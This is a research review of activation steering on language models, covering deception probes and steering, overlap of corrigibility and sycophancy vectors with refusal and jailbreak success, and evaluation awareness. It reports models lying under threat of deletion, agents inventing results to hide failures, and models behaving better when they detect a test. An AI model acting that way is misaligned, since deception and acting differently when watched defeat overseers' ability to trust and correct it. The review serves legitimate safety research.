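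Even when the model isn't instructed to lie, the wording of its replies can mislead a deception probe. Al Zami and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play deceptive and honest characters, and computed directions from the difference between the two groups' mean activations. One direction, based on characters who falsely deny knowing something, was tested on replies in which the model denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. On 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, the three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.73.

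Al Zami and colleagues did better on the identical replies with a different contrast set. They paired questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody can answer, and placed the same scripted denial after both. The resulting direction scored 0.79, but it may partly reflect the subject matter, because the lies and honest denials in the test answered different questions.

### Steering models that lie on request or under threat

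Huan and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They took the first principal component of the activation differences in their 200 pairs, which is the line along which the differences vary most. They steered the model along this line at layers 10 to 15, where it pointed the right way for every pair. When told to lie, the model was honest 20% of the time. Steering towards honesty raised this to 60%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. Steering towards honesty also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 61.3% to 59.7%.

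Because the test prompts also told the model to lie, the steering may simply have cancelled that instruction. A second experiment gives better evidence because the model played a sales agent that had a reason to mislead the buyer but no instruction to lie. The agent made fewer sales when steered towards honesty. But at a given level of honesty, steered agents generally sold more than agents made honest through prompts alone.

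Huan and colleagues also traced how the model forms a lie. They zeroed the MLP outputs at the chat-template tokens, a few layers at a time. Doing this in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth despite instructions to lie, but had much less effect when the model was already trying to answer truthfully. The template tokens attended to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The last token then used the result around layer 13, so the model forms a one-word lie before its reply begins, much as it does a refusal.

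Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. The researchers had chosen these heads for this effect, on questions that the model nearly always answered correctly unless told to lie.

A reasoning model's written thinking can show whether a false answer was deliberate. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied one such model, QwQ-32B. In their first experiment, the system prompt stated a fact and threatened the model with deletion if it revealed the truth. The model lied in at least 60% of its yes-or-no answers on every category of fact. The researchers extracted a direction by comparing prompts with and without the threat, and used it to detect deception with 89% accuracy.

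They then added the direction at layers 39 to 55, using a prompt that said the model could choose to lie or be honest. Lying rose from zero to 40%, and 8% of replies broke the rules for the answer. The two sides of the contrast set differ in the threat, so the direction may represent pressure to lie. In one steered reply, the model reasoned that the user wanted it to lie, which fits this interpretation.

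In the second experiment, the model had a job and a secret, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and users asked questions that might expose it. A judge model scored how deceptive the replies were. The average was 0.70 when the prompt left the model to choose whether to be honest and 0.53 when the prompt told it to be honest. Adding the direction between these two prompts lowered the 0.70 average to 0.59, about two thirds of the effect of the honesty instruction, and subtracting it raised the average to 0.83. The paper reports no random-direction control for either experiment.

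### Reading without control

Nyoma tried to steer Qwen2.5 1.5B into lying and back to honesty, and failed at both. The steering vector was the average difference between lying and honest activations, extracted at several layers. Nyoma first added it while the model answered eight questions that it normally got right. None of the steered answers contained the correct word, but the text had become incoherent, with "Snowfall" in place of Everest. When Nyoma counted only specific, plausible false answers, none of the eight replies qualified at any layer or strength. At moderate strength, the model tended to say that it was unsure. Subtracting the vector while the model lied did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

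*Rift* contrasts this failure with an AUROC of 0.93 for reading deception, but that figure is an average for separate probes, not a result for the steering vector. Nyoma trained these probes on one model family and tested them on another, after converting activations into similarities to 48 neutral prompts. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, transfer involving the model Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The steering test also used only eight questions, so a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail on all of them about 6% of the time.

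Al Zami and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested the same directions for both reading and control, in a much larger model. On a separate set of answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a supervised probe and their widest persona direction distinguished lies from honest answers almost equally well (AUROC 0.971 and 0.977). They then added each direction while the model answered 27 scenarios that gave it an embarrassing fact and a reason to hide that fact. The persona direction cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20. The probe's direction lowered it by only 0.09, which could be chance. Two random directions did not reproduce the persona direction's effect.

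Two directions can detect lies equally well but differ greatly in how much they change behaviour. It is less clear that the persona direction controls deception itself, because the steered answers also imitated how the deceptive characters speak. The test used one answer per scenario, and a single AI scored every answer.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a readable direction in models trained on wrong answers, but its steering results are not evidence for or against the direction having a causal role.

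### Instructed and spontaneous lies in one model

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies told on request with unprompted ones in Llama 3.1 70B. Every scenario contains a fact followed by a question about it. In the instructed set, the system prompt tells the model to answer honestly, to fabricate something false or to omit something relevant. The spontaneous set gives the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. For example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory that faces heavy fines if it reports an injury. A judge model labelled the spontaneous replies.

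Spontaneous and instructed deception share part of their representation. Their directions, averaged over the tokens of the reply, had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous deception.

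The instructed directions generally worked better for steering. The table shows the average deception score (0 to 100) on spontaneous prompts. Luikham took the directions from the last token of the prompt and applied them at layers 19 to 32.

| Direction | Fabrication, after subtracting | Fabrication, after adding | Omission, after subtracting | Omission, after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
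| Instructed | 1.3 | 84.8 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous | 3.6 | 45.9 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Six random directions | 4.1–10.5 | 3.9–7.3 | 44.7–59.9 | 37.1–51.7 |

All the extracted directions had effects outside the random range, and average coherence stayed at 93 or more out of 100. Adding the instructed direction made a mostly truthful model fabricate fluently, which Nyoma could not achieve. The direction also worked on prompts with no instruction to lie, so it must do more than cancel or imitate such an instruction.

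Because the model rarely fabricated without prompting, Luikham also looked separately at the scenarios where it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86.2% honest, which match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest on average. These scenarios were selected because the model had fabricated once, so some replies would probably have been honest on a second attempt anyway. Without the random control, all of the changes would have been attributed to the instructed and spontaneous directions.

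The coherence scores help catch a different error, in which the judge counts garbled replies as omissions. When Luikham took the spontaneous omission direction from the reply tokens and subtracted it at a higher strength, the omission score rose from 49.7 to 75.4, the opposite of the intended effect. Coherence fell from 100 to 56. Garbled replies leave out the relevant fact, which may explain the higher omission score. The judge also rated garbled text as more coherent than a human rater did. Among replies that the judge scored below 90 for coherence, its average was 50 and the human's was 24.

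Directions from the last prompt token steered deception best, even though a probe at that token detected spontaneous deception with only 53% accuracy, barely above chance. This may be because averaging over many prompts can reveal a small, consistent difference that is too weak to classify any single prompt. Steering then amplifies that difference.

The study covers one model, and another model wrote the scenarios. The judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels.

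### When the model commits to deceiving

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence at which a reasoning model turns to deception. They tested four models in a bluffing card game, a maze, financial advice, used-car sales and a salary negotiation. They never prompted the models to deceive, but each setting rewarded deception, and they used fixed rules to determine what counted as deceptive.

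Merrill and Srivastava cut off a model's written reasoning after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They call a rise of more than 30 percentage points in the deception rate from one sentence to the next a commitment juncture. For example, if 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive when the text stops just before a sentence, and 35 of 50 when it includes that sentence, the sentence raises the rate from 20% to 70%.

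Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive runs contained such a juncture. On average, the first one came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In the remaining runs, the chance of deception may have built up gradually or been high from the start.

To find the attention heads involved, the researchers paired each deceptive sentence with an honest alternative that followed the same text. They then copied the activations of selected heads from the honest version into the deceptive one. Using only the card game, they selected between 8 and 128 heads per model, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total. In the other four settings, copying these heads' activations reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%. Copying the activations of random heads, even from the same layers, usually reduced it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Copying activations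 from unrelated deceptive sentences also had less effect than copying them from honest ones, so simply replacing the activations does not explain the result.

Lowering the probability of one deceptive sentence may not stop a model from deceiving in other words. Merrill and Srivastava therefore also tested the behaviour of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Starting from points where deception was likely, they added an honesty direction at the selected heads for the next 50 tokens, and the deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The effect was modest, and the model could return to deception once the steering stopped. The labels also do not always reflect intent. In the maze, any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the model has misjudged the route.

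In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) steered agents for whole tasks rather than for 50 tokens. The agents ran on Qwen3-14B and met obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file, which they could either report or hide by inventing a result. A detector predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.89 from activations before the first openly honest or deceptive step. It did about as well when the last seven steps before that point were left out.

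When the detector flagged a run, the researchers added an honesty direction at every layer. They had computed this direction within each type of task and then averaged the results, so that it would not simply distinguish one task from another. Of the deceptive runs that the detector flagged, 56% became honest, but 13 of the 48 honest runs it flagged became deceptive. Overall, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. The random directions in Luikham's test suggest that some runs may have changed only because the model generated them again.

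### Why the results disagree

Model size may contribute to these mixed results. Nyoma's failure came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the successes came from models with 7 to 70 billion. But in a 70-billion-parameter model, a persona direction had a clear effect and Al Zami and colleagues' probe direction did not. None of these studies applied one steering method across a wide range of sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

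The evidence that the contrast set matters is stronger. In Luikham's experiments, subtracting the instructed direction cut the fabrication score on instructed lies from 91.0 to 6.9, while subtracting the spontaneous direction cut it only to 37.8. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) compared honest and dishonest continuations from the same point in an agent's run, so the context was identical. Their honesty direction cut false reports from 71% to 44% in the kind of episode it was extracted from, but did not help in other episodes, where the lies took different forms. So a direction can affect one form of deception without controlling deception in general.

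The choice of layers may matter too. Nyoma seems to have steered one layer at a time, while Huan and colleagues steered six together, Luikham fourteen, and Wang, Zhang and Sun seventeen. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that the direction for factual truth tends to rotate when a model is prompted to lie, so a vector from one layer may be a poor fit for another. However, Al Zami and colleagues changed behaviour by steering a single layer.

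Token position is a weaker explanation for Nyoma's failure. *Rift* generally takes its activations from the last token, the position that worked best for Luikham. Al Zami and colleagues averaged activations over the whole reply and still found a direction that steered the model.

Deception, unlike refusal, can begin or resume at many points in a long reply. This could explain why brief steering had only a modest effect in Merrill and Srivastava's test. It cannot explain Nyoma's result, because the questions there needed only short factual answers.

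The studies also set different standards for success. In Wang, Zhang and Sun's yes-or-no test, changing one word is enough to produce a coherent lie. Nyoma's model had to invent a plausible wrong answer, and the failed experiment would have counted as a complete success under Nyoma's first, looser criterion. Luikham's results are the best evidence that steering can produce deception under a demanding standard, because they include free-form replies, random directions and coherence scores.

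### Steps carried out so far

Researchers have extracted deception directions many times, but they have only partly separated lying from the instructions, wording and topics that accompany it. When intervening on the model, they have mostly added or subtracted a vector. None of these studies used directional or mean-reset ablation to test lying, so they do not show whether a model needs the direction to lie. Huan and colleagues zeroed MLP outputs and attention heads, and Merrill and Srivastava replaced the activations of attention heads, but each of these components can carry many directions.

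None of them took the third step of training a model to stay honest while someone removes an honesty direction or adds a deception direction. They also did not test the risk that a model learns to hide its deception from a detector. Nyoma found that telling a model to conceal its lies did not make them harder to detect, but Nyoma and Fayyazi et al. both leave open whether training could make them harder to detect.

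## Corrigibility, power-seeking and sycophancy: directions that overlap with refusal

Deception is one of several traits that developers would like to measure and control before they give a model more autonomy. Researchers have also extracted directions for the following four:

- *Corrigibility* is a model's willingness to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down.
- *Power-seeking* is a tendency to want more influence or resources than a task requires.
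- *Self-awareness* here means only that a model describes itself accurately as an AI language model.
- *Sycophancy* is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy.

Steering along these directions often changes something else as well, namely how readily the model answers harmful requests.

### Extraction from multiple-choice answers

The usual method is the contrastive activation addition that Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023. The contrast set consists of questions with two lettered answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. Researchers append each letter in turn and record the activation at that letter. With h(q, a) for the activation when answer a follows question q, the trait vector is

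v = average over all questions of [h(q, trait answer) − h(q, opposite answer)]

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter, so differences in topic and wording cancel out. But the researchers supply that letter, so the vector reflects how the model represents an answer it is given rather than how it would choose one.

Choosing a multiple-choice answer is also a narrow kind of behaviour. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured both multiple-choice answers and free text. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the power-seeking vector raised the probability of the power-seeking answer from 60% to 76%, and raised a judge model's power-seeking score for free text by 1.10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Multiple choice left little room to measure an increase in corrigibility, because the three unsteered models already gave the corrigible answer a probability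 of 89 to 92%.

Neither measure covers how a model acts during a task. A model could write that it accepts being shut down and still work around a shutdown command, and none of the studies in this section tested for this.

### Steering and jailbreaks

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for nine traits, including corrigibility, self-awareness, sycophancy and survival instinct, but not power-seeking. They added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 while six models responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The models received each request on its own and in two simple jailbreak templates, one dictating an agreeable opening sentence and the other forbidding apologies and similar phrases.

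On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the jailbreak templates, many changes exceeded 30 points, and the largest were a rise of 57 and a fall of 50. Steering towards sycophancy or self-awareness generally made the jailbreaks more successful. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful, even though the trait sounds dangerous, so a trait's name is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Reversing the sign of the vector roughly reversed the effect, which would be unlikely if steering only damaged the model.

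The overlap with refusal was a better guide. Li and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each model with the 2024 procedure and computed its cosine with each trait vector. They summarised a vector's effect as the average change in attack success per unit of strength:

slope = (attack success at 1.5 − attack success at −1.5) / 3

Vectors pointing against the refusal direction tended to have positive slopes, while those pointing along it tended to have negative slopes. In Qwen2.5 14B, with the template that dictates an opening, a 0.1 lower cosine with the refusal direction was associated with a slope about 18 points higher.

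The researchers then used directional ablation to remove the overlap from each vector before adding it. The table shows results for the same template. The last two columns give the average absolute change in attack success, in percentage points, over all traits and strengths.

| Model | Correlation between cosine and slope | Change with original vectors | Change with edited vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
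| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The smallest model looks like an exception under this template because steering hardly affected it, which left little effect for the overlap to predict. Its correlations were −0.82 on plain requests and −0.94 under the other template.

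Removing the overlap reduced the effect by 11 to 25%, depending on the model, when averaged over plain requests and both templates. That is surprisingly little, given how well the overlap predicts the slopes. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal also depends on other directions, which the edited vectors still affect, and that later layers may turn the rest of the vector into a new change along the refusal direction. The second explanation is plausible because perpendicular directions need not be representationally independent. The cosine may also partly reflect something broader. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, and those that oppose refusal may all encode a general readiness to comply, most of which lies outside the refusal direction.

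The same overlap affected how often models refused harmless requests. The self-awareness vector reduced these refusals in the Qwen models, while a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, sharply increased them. MMLU accuracy changed by up to 12.3 points in Qwen2.5 7B and 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B, although the paper describes general abilities as virtually unchanged.

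### Ablating a vector and ablating a model

Li and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from the steering vector but not from the model's activations. Suppose each activation has two components, the first along the refusal direction. A harmful request produces the activation (5, 1), and the trait's steering vector is (−3, 4), which has a cosine of −0.6 with the refusal direction. Ablation changes the steering vector to (0, 4) and leaves the activation at (5, 1).

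| Intervention on (5, 1) | Result | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 5 |
| Add the original trait vector | (2, 5) | 2 |
| Add the edited trait vector | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Ablate the refusal direction in the model | (0, 1) | 0 |

Adding the edited vector leaves the model's own refusal signal in place, because the edit removed only the part of the vector that would have subtracted from it. The experiment therefore tests whether the side effect of steering depends on the vector's overlap with refusal, not whether a model needs its corrigibility direction to be corrigible. Testing the latter would require removing the corrigibility direction from an unsteered model's activations and seeing whether the model stopped accepting correction.

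### Learning which part to remove

Since the standard refusal direction accounts for only part of the problem, Li and Kasneci searched for a better direction to remove. Their method is called CAST, for Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering. It starts from a random unit vector w, subtracts (w·v)w from the trait vector v, and stretches the result back to the original length. Gradient descent then adjusts w to reduce

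L = S + λ₁(E − ε) + λ₂F

- S is low if the steered model gives refusal words at least as much probability on harmful requests as the unsteered model does.
- E measures how far the edited vector's output departs from the original vector's output on questions about the trait, and ε is the departure allowed.
- F measures any increase in the probability of refusal words on harmless requests.

Each of the weights λ₁ and λ₂ automatically increases while its limit is exceeded and decreases, but never below zero, while the limit is met.

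The researchers applied CAST to vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. They tested the results on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which they had not used in training. The table shows the average attack success rate over all traits and tests.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
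| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Corrigibility, a trait that developers usually want, had some of the worst side effects. Steering Llama towards it raised the success of the template that forbids apologies by 46.5 points, possibly because a vector for accepting correction also makes the model more willing to do whatever the user asks. CAST reduced this rise to 3.6 points. It was less effective under stronger steering, where the template that dictates an opening still gained 12.5 points with the edited vector, compared with 47.2 with the original.

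The edited vectors mostly kept their intended effect. On average, their effect on the judged trait was 105% of the original vectors' effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B. Refusals of XSTest's safe questions rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

Li and Kasneci's results support the claim that a safer vector with a similar effect exists. This is weaker than their conclusion that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that produces the trait, because subtracting a learned direction can add a component that the original vector lacked. For example, suppose the first number of a vector is its trait component and the second its refusal component. Removing the component along w = (0.6, −0.8) from (4, 0) leaves (2.56, 1.92), so the refusal component rises from 0 to 1.92.

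Something like this happened when the researchers dropped the limits on E and F for Llama's corrigibility vector. The edited vector raised needless refusals by 50 points and lowered the corrigibility score by 4.15. An added push towards refusal might also explain why CAST lowered the Qwen models' attack success rates below their unsteered levels, which removing a harmful part would not do by itself. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same push should weaken refusal when the steering strength is negative. In Qwen2.5 7B, the edited vectors made most of the jailbreaks less successful whichever way the researchers steered.

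### A transfer test on sycophancy

CAST learns a new direction for each trait, although one direction should repair them all if every trait vector weakens safety through the same component. The learned directions for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness were related but far from identical, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 depending on the pair and the model.

Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions in Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, which had not been used to learn them. The original sycophancy vector raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 points. Removing the average direction cut this rise to 4.7 points, so more than half of the rise came from something the traits share. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought the rate 5.5 points below that of the unsteered model.

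However, the original vector increased judged sycophancy by only 0.047 on the ten-point scale, and it changed the model's response to jailbreaks far more visibly. The test is therefore informative about shared damage to refusal, but it provides little evidence about whether the repair preserves sycophancy steering, because there was almost no effect to preserve. A vector that made replies shorter also raised attack success, by 8.0 points, so the problem extends beyond traits with an obvious link to safety.

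### Specificity as a test

The sycophancy vector would look harmless in an experiment that measured only sycophancy. A direction is *specific* if changing it affects the intended behaviour and has little effect on others. A direction can have a much larger effect than random vectors and still not be specific, because it changes many behaviours at once.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark for specificity from 18 datasets in nine areas, such as bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour. They steered three models with five methods to weaken refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and measured the effects on all the other areas. Two formulas summarise each intervention:

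effectiveness = average of (score after − score before) / (1 − score before), over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²), over all other datasets

Raising a target score from 0.8 to 0.9 gives an effectiveness of 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap to 1. Changes of +0.1 and −0.1 on two other datasets give an entanglement of 0.1 rather than zero, because squaring the changes stops them from cancelling out. Squaring also makes an accidental improvement count as a side effect.

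Steering barely affected reasoning, with average entanglement below 2% for every target behaviour. Social behaviours and moral or political judgements changed most, with entanglement above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

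This benchmark measures sycophancy only as a side effect. Weakening refusal consistently made models more sycophantic, which complements the finding that sycophancy vectors weaken refusal. It also fits the 2024 result that models without their refusal direction were less likely to correct a user's false premise.

The side effects also depended on the method. Siu and colleagues applied the vector only to prompts whose activations resembled those of the target behaviour. For refusal, this was about as effective as unrestricted steering and caused much less entanglement. It worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones.

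### Forecasting side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured specificity on a larger scale. They defined 67 behaviours, from humour and empathy to strictness in refusing, and extracted a direction for each in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were extracted for. The researchers steered with each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

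Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths. In a small control, random directions moved scores by about 0.007. A single contrast between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation, so a direction named for initiative or for giving examples may mostly make the model write more.

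The side effects of steering were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

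The cosine with the refusal direction also failed to predict the effect on refusal, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.11. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose results would imply a strong positive correlation. Differences between the tests could explain this. Ong and colleagues averaged over six kinds of prompt, of which only the borderline harmful requests gave the models much reason to refuse. They also used no jailbreaks, which can bring a model close enough to the point where it stops refusing that a small push along the refusal direction changes the outcome. A low cosine is still poor evidence that a vector is safe, since the edited vectors in the March study had no overlap left with the refusal direction and kept most of their effect.

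Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no steered text. They fit a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place, and a probe p for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering with v is

predicted side effect = (Wv)·p

Here v and p play different roles, so swapping the two behaviours can change the forecast. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity reached 66 to 75% on its own top tenth, so the forecast's advantage in predicting signs is small and could be chance. The forecast was clearly better than cosine similarity at ranking side effects, although its average rank correlation with the measured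 effects was only 0.27 to 0.39. Knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed was a better guide than the forecast to which effects would be large.

These results depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model largely agreed with the first, but one human rater's scores met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four of fifteen behaviours.

### What researchers have tested for these traits

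Researchers have extracted directions for corrigibility, power-seeking, self-awareness and sycophancy, and added them to models. There is reasonable evidence that these directions control the first three traits in free text, but only weak evidence for sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B. There is no evidence that they control what models do when they take actions.

Li and colleagues removed components from steering vectors, as did Li and Kasneci. Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models and observed sycophancy as a by-product. None of these studies ablated a trait's own direction in an unsteered model, so it remains unknown whether any of the four traits depends on its direction.

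They also did not take the third step, such as training a model to stay corrigible while someone removes its corrigibility direction. CAST helps developers steer a model without weakening its refusals, but it does not protect a model with public weights, because anyone with the weights can add the original vector.

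## Awareness of being tested

Most of the results so far come from tests with invented requests or scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this *evaluation awareness* and considers it a key problem for alignment tests. If a model is cautious only when it detects a test, the test overstates how safe the model is. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already affected alignment test results. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

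More realistic tests can only partly solve the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet used for, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however convincing the details are. Researchers have therefore looked for a direction that represents awareness of being tested, so that they can weaken it during testing.

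### Contrasting tests with deployment

The usual contrast set describes a situation either as a test or as *deployment* (real use). For example, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and its partner says that it is talking to a real user. The awareness vector is the average difference in activations between the test prompts and their deployment partners. Adding this vector pushes the model towards treating its situation as a test, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

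*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B separate test prompts from deployment prompts and also classify existing safety tests as tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that the signal distinguishing the two kinds of prompt grows with model size across 15 models. But tests often look different from ordinary requests, so a probe may detect their format. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* controlled for format in Llama 3.1 8B, and a difference-in-means direction still detected whether a prompt described a test, with an AUROC of about 0.81.

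*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a different contrast, between written reasoning that mentions a test and reasoning that does not. Steering along the resulting direction changed how models handled harmful requests, but the size and even the sign of the effect varied between models. A direction built this way may represent mentioning a test rather than recognising one.

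### A model with a known habit

To check whether steering makes a model behave as it would in deployment, researchers need to know what that behaviour is. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, therefore trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia to write type hints in tests but not in deployment. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. The model also learned to treat any contact with a certain fictional company as a test.

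In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report that steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints in tests. The researchers could check that this moved the model towards its deployment behaviour because they already knew what that behaviour was. Evaluators cannot make this check on an ordinary model, whose deployment behaviour is what they want to find out. The trained habit was also simple and harmless, so the result may not carry over to a model that hides serious misbehaviour.

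### Tests of capability and tests of safety

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examines whether awareness of being tested is a single property, using a vector from Hua and colleagues. The vector is the average of 16 contrasts between system prompts about testing and about deployment. Zhuang and Aranguri chose the 55 harmful requests from the safety benchmark FORTRESS that most often led Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to write that it might be in a test. They added the vector at four layers, with a strength of 0.6 in one condition and −0.6 in another, and generated 500 replies per request in each.

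A grader model then identified replies that mentioned a test and classified them by the kind of test they described. Awareness is *capability-framed* if the reply describes a test of what the model can do, such as follow complex instructions, and *safety-framed* if it describes a test of what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse. The first two columns of figures show how often the model complied with the harmful request under each framing. The last two show how common each framing was among replies that mentioned a test. The rest of these replies mentioned both kinds of test or did not specify one.

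| Steering | Complied, capability-framed | Complied, safety-framed | Share capability-framed | Share safety-framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.2% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| Towards deployment | 59.6% | 36.1% | 18.7% | 37.7% |
| Towards testing | 71.3% | 25.8% | 57.0% | 19.4% |

In every condition, the model complied much more often when its reply framed the test as one of capabilities. Steering towards testing nearly doubled the share of capability-framed replies and more than halved the share of safety-framed ones. The vector therefore seems mainly to strengthen the model's belief that its capabilities are being tested, although evaluators usually worry about safety tests. This comparison does not prove that steering turned one belief into the other, because steering also changes which replies mention a test.

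These results make a single awareness rate hard to interpret. Suppose 40 of 100 replies mention a test, 20 describing it as a capability test and 20 as a safety test, and steering removes all the mentions of a capability test. The awareness rate falls by half, but all the mentions of a safety test remain, which are the most closely associated with refusal.

Without steering, the model in Zhuang and Aranguri's study refused 35% of the time when it mentioned no test, 43% with capability framing and 80% with safety framing. Both kinds of awareness went with more refusals, but the increase was far larger for safety framing. These results don't support Zhuang and Aranguri's stronger claim that the two framings have opposite relationships with refusal.

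The researchers tested whether the framing affects the reply by inserting sentences into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. A sentence about following complex instructions and one about the model's "ability to refuse" produced compliance rates 21.9 points apart. According to the paper's results section, safety-framed sentences increased compliance, but according to its discussion, they increased refusal. The discussion is probably right, since it agrees with the table above and the paper's charts plot refusal rates. Mentioning an ability to refuse may also prompt a refusal by itself, regardless of any awareness of being tested.

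The study covers one benchmark, and the steering results come from one model. The figures for steering towards deployment are especially uncertain because only 40 of the requests still produced enough mentions of a test to compare. But other work also suggests that the kind of test matters. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* contrasts prompts where the model is told it will be graded automatically with prompts where it is told a human will grade it, and reports that steering Qwen3.6-27B towards automatic grading made its behaviour worse.

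### Suppressing awareness before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using such steering to test the safety of a commercial model. As training progressed, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often that it was being tested, and features associated with fake or fictional content became more active on test scenarios. Anthropic selected 14 vectors that might support this awareness. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, and four were contrasts between prompts, such as one describing a simulated conversation for testing and one describing an ordinary conversation. It then subtracted each vector at every token.

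The experiment used 100 scenarios in which the model acts as an agent and has an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never took a harmful action. Subtracting any of the vectors made it mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also led to harmful actions, usually in 5% of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 to 9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

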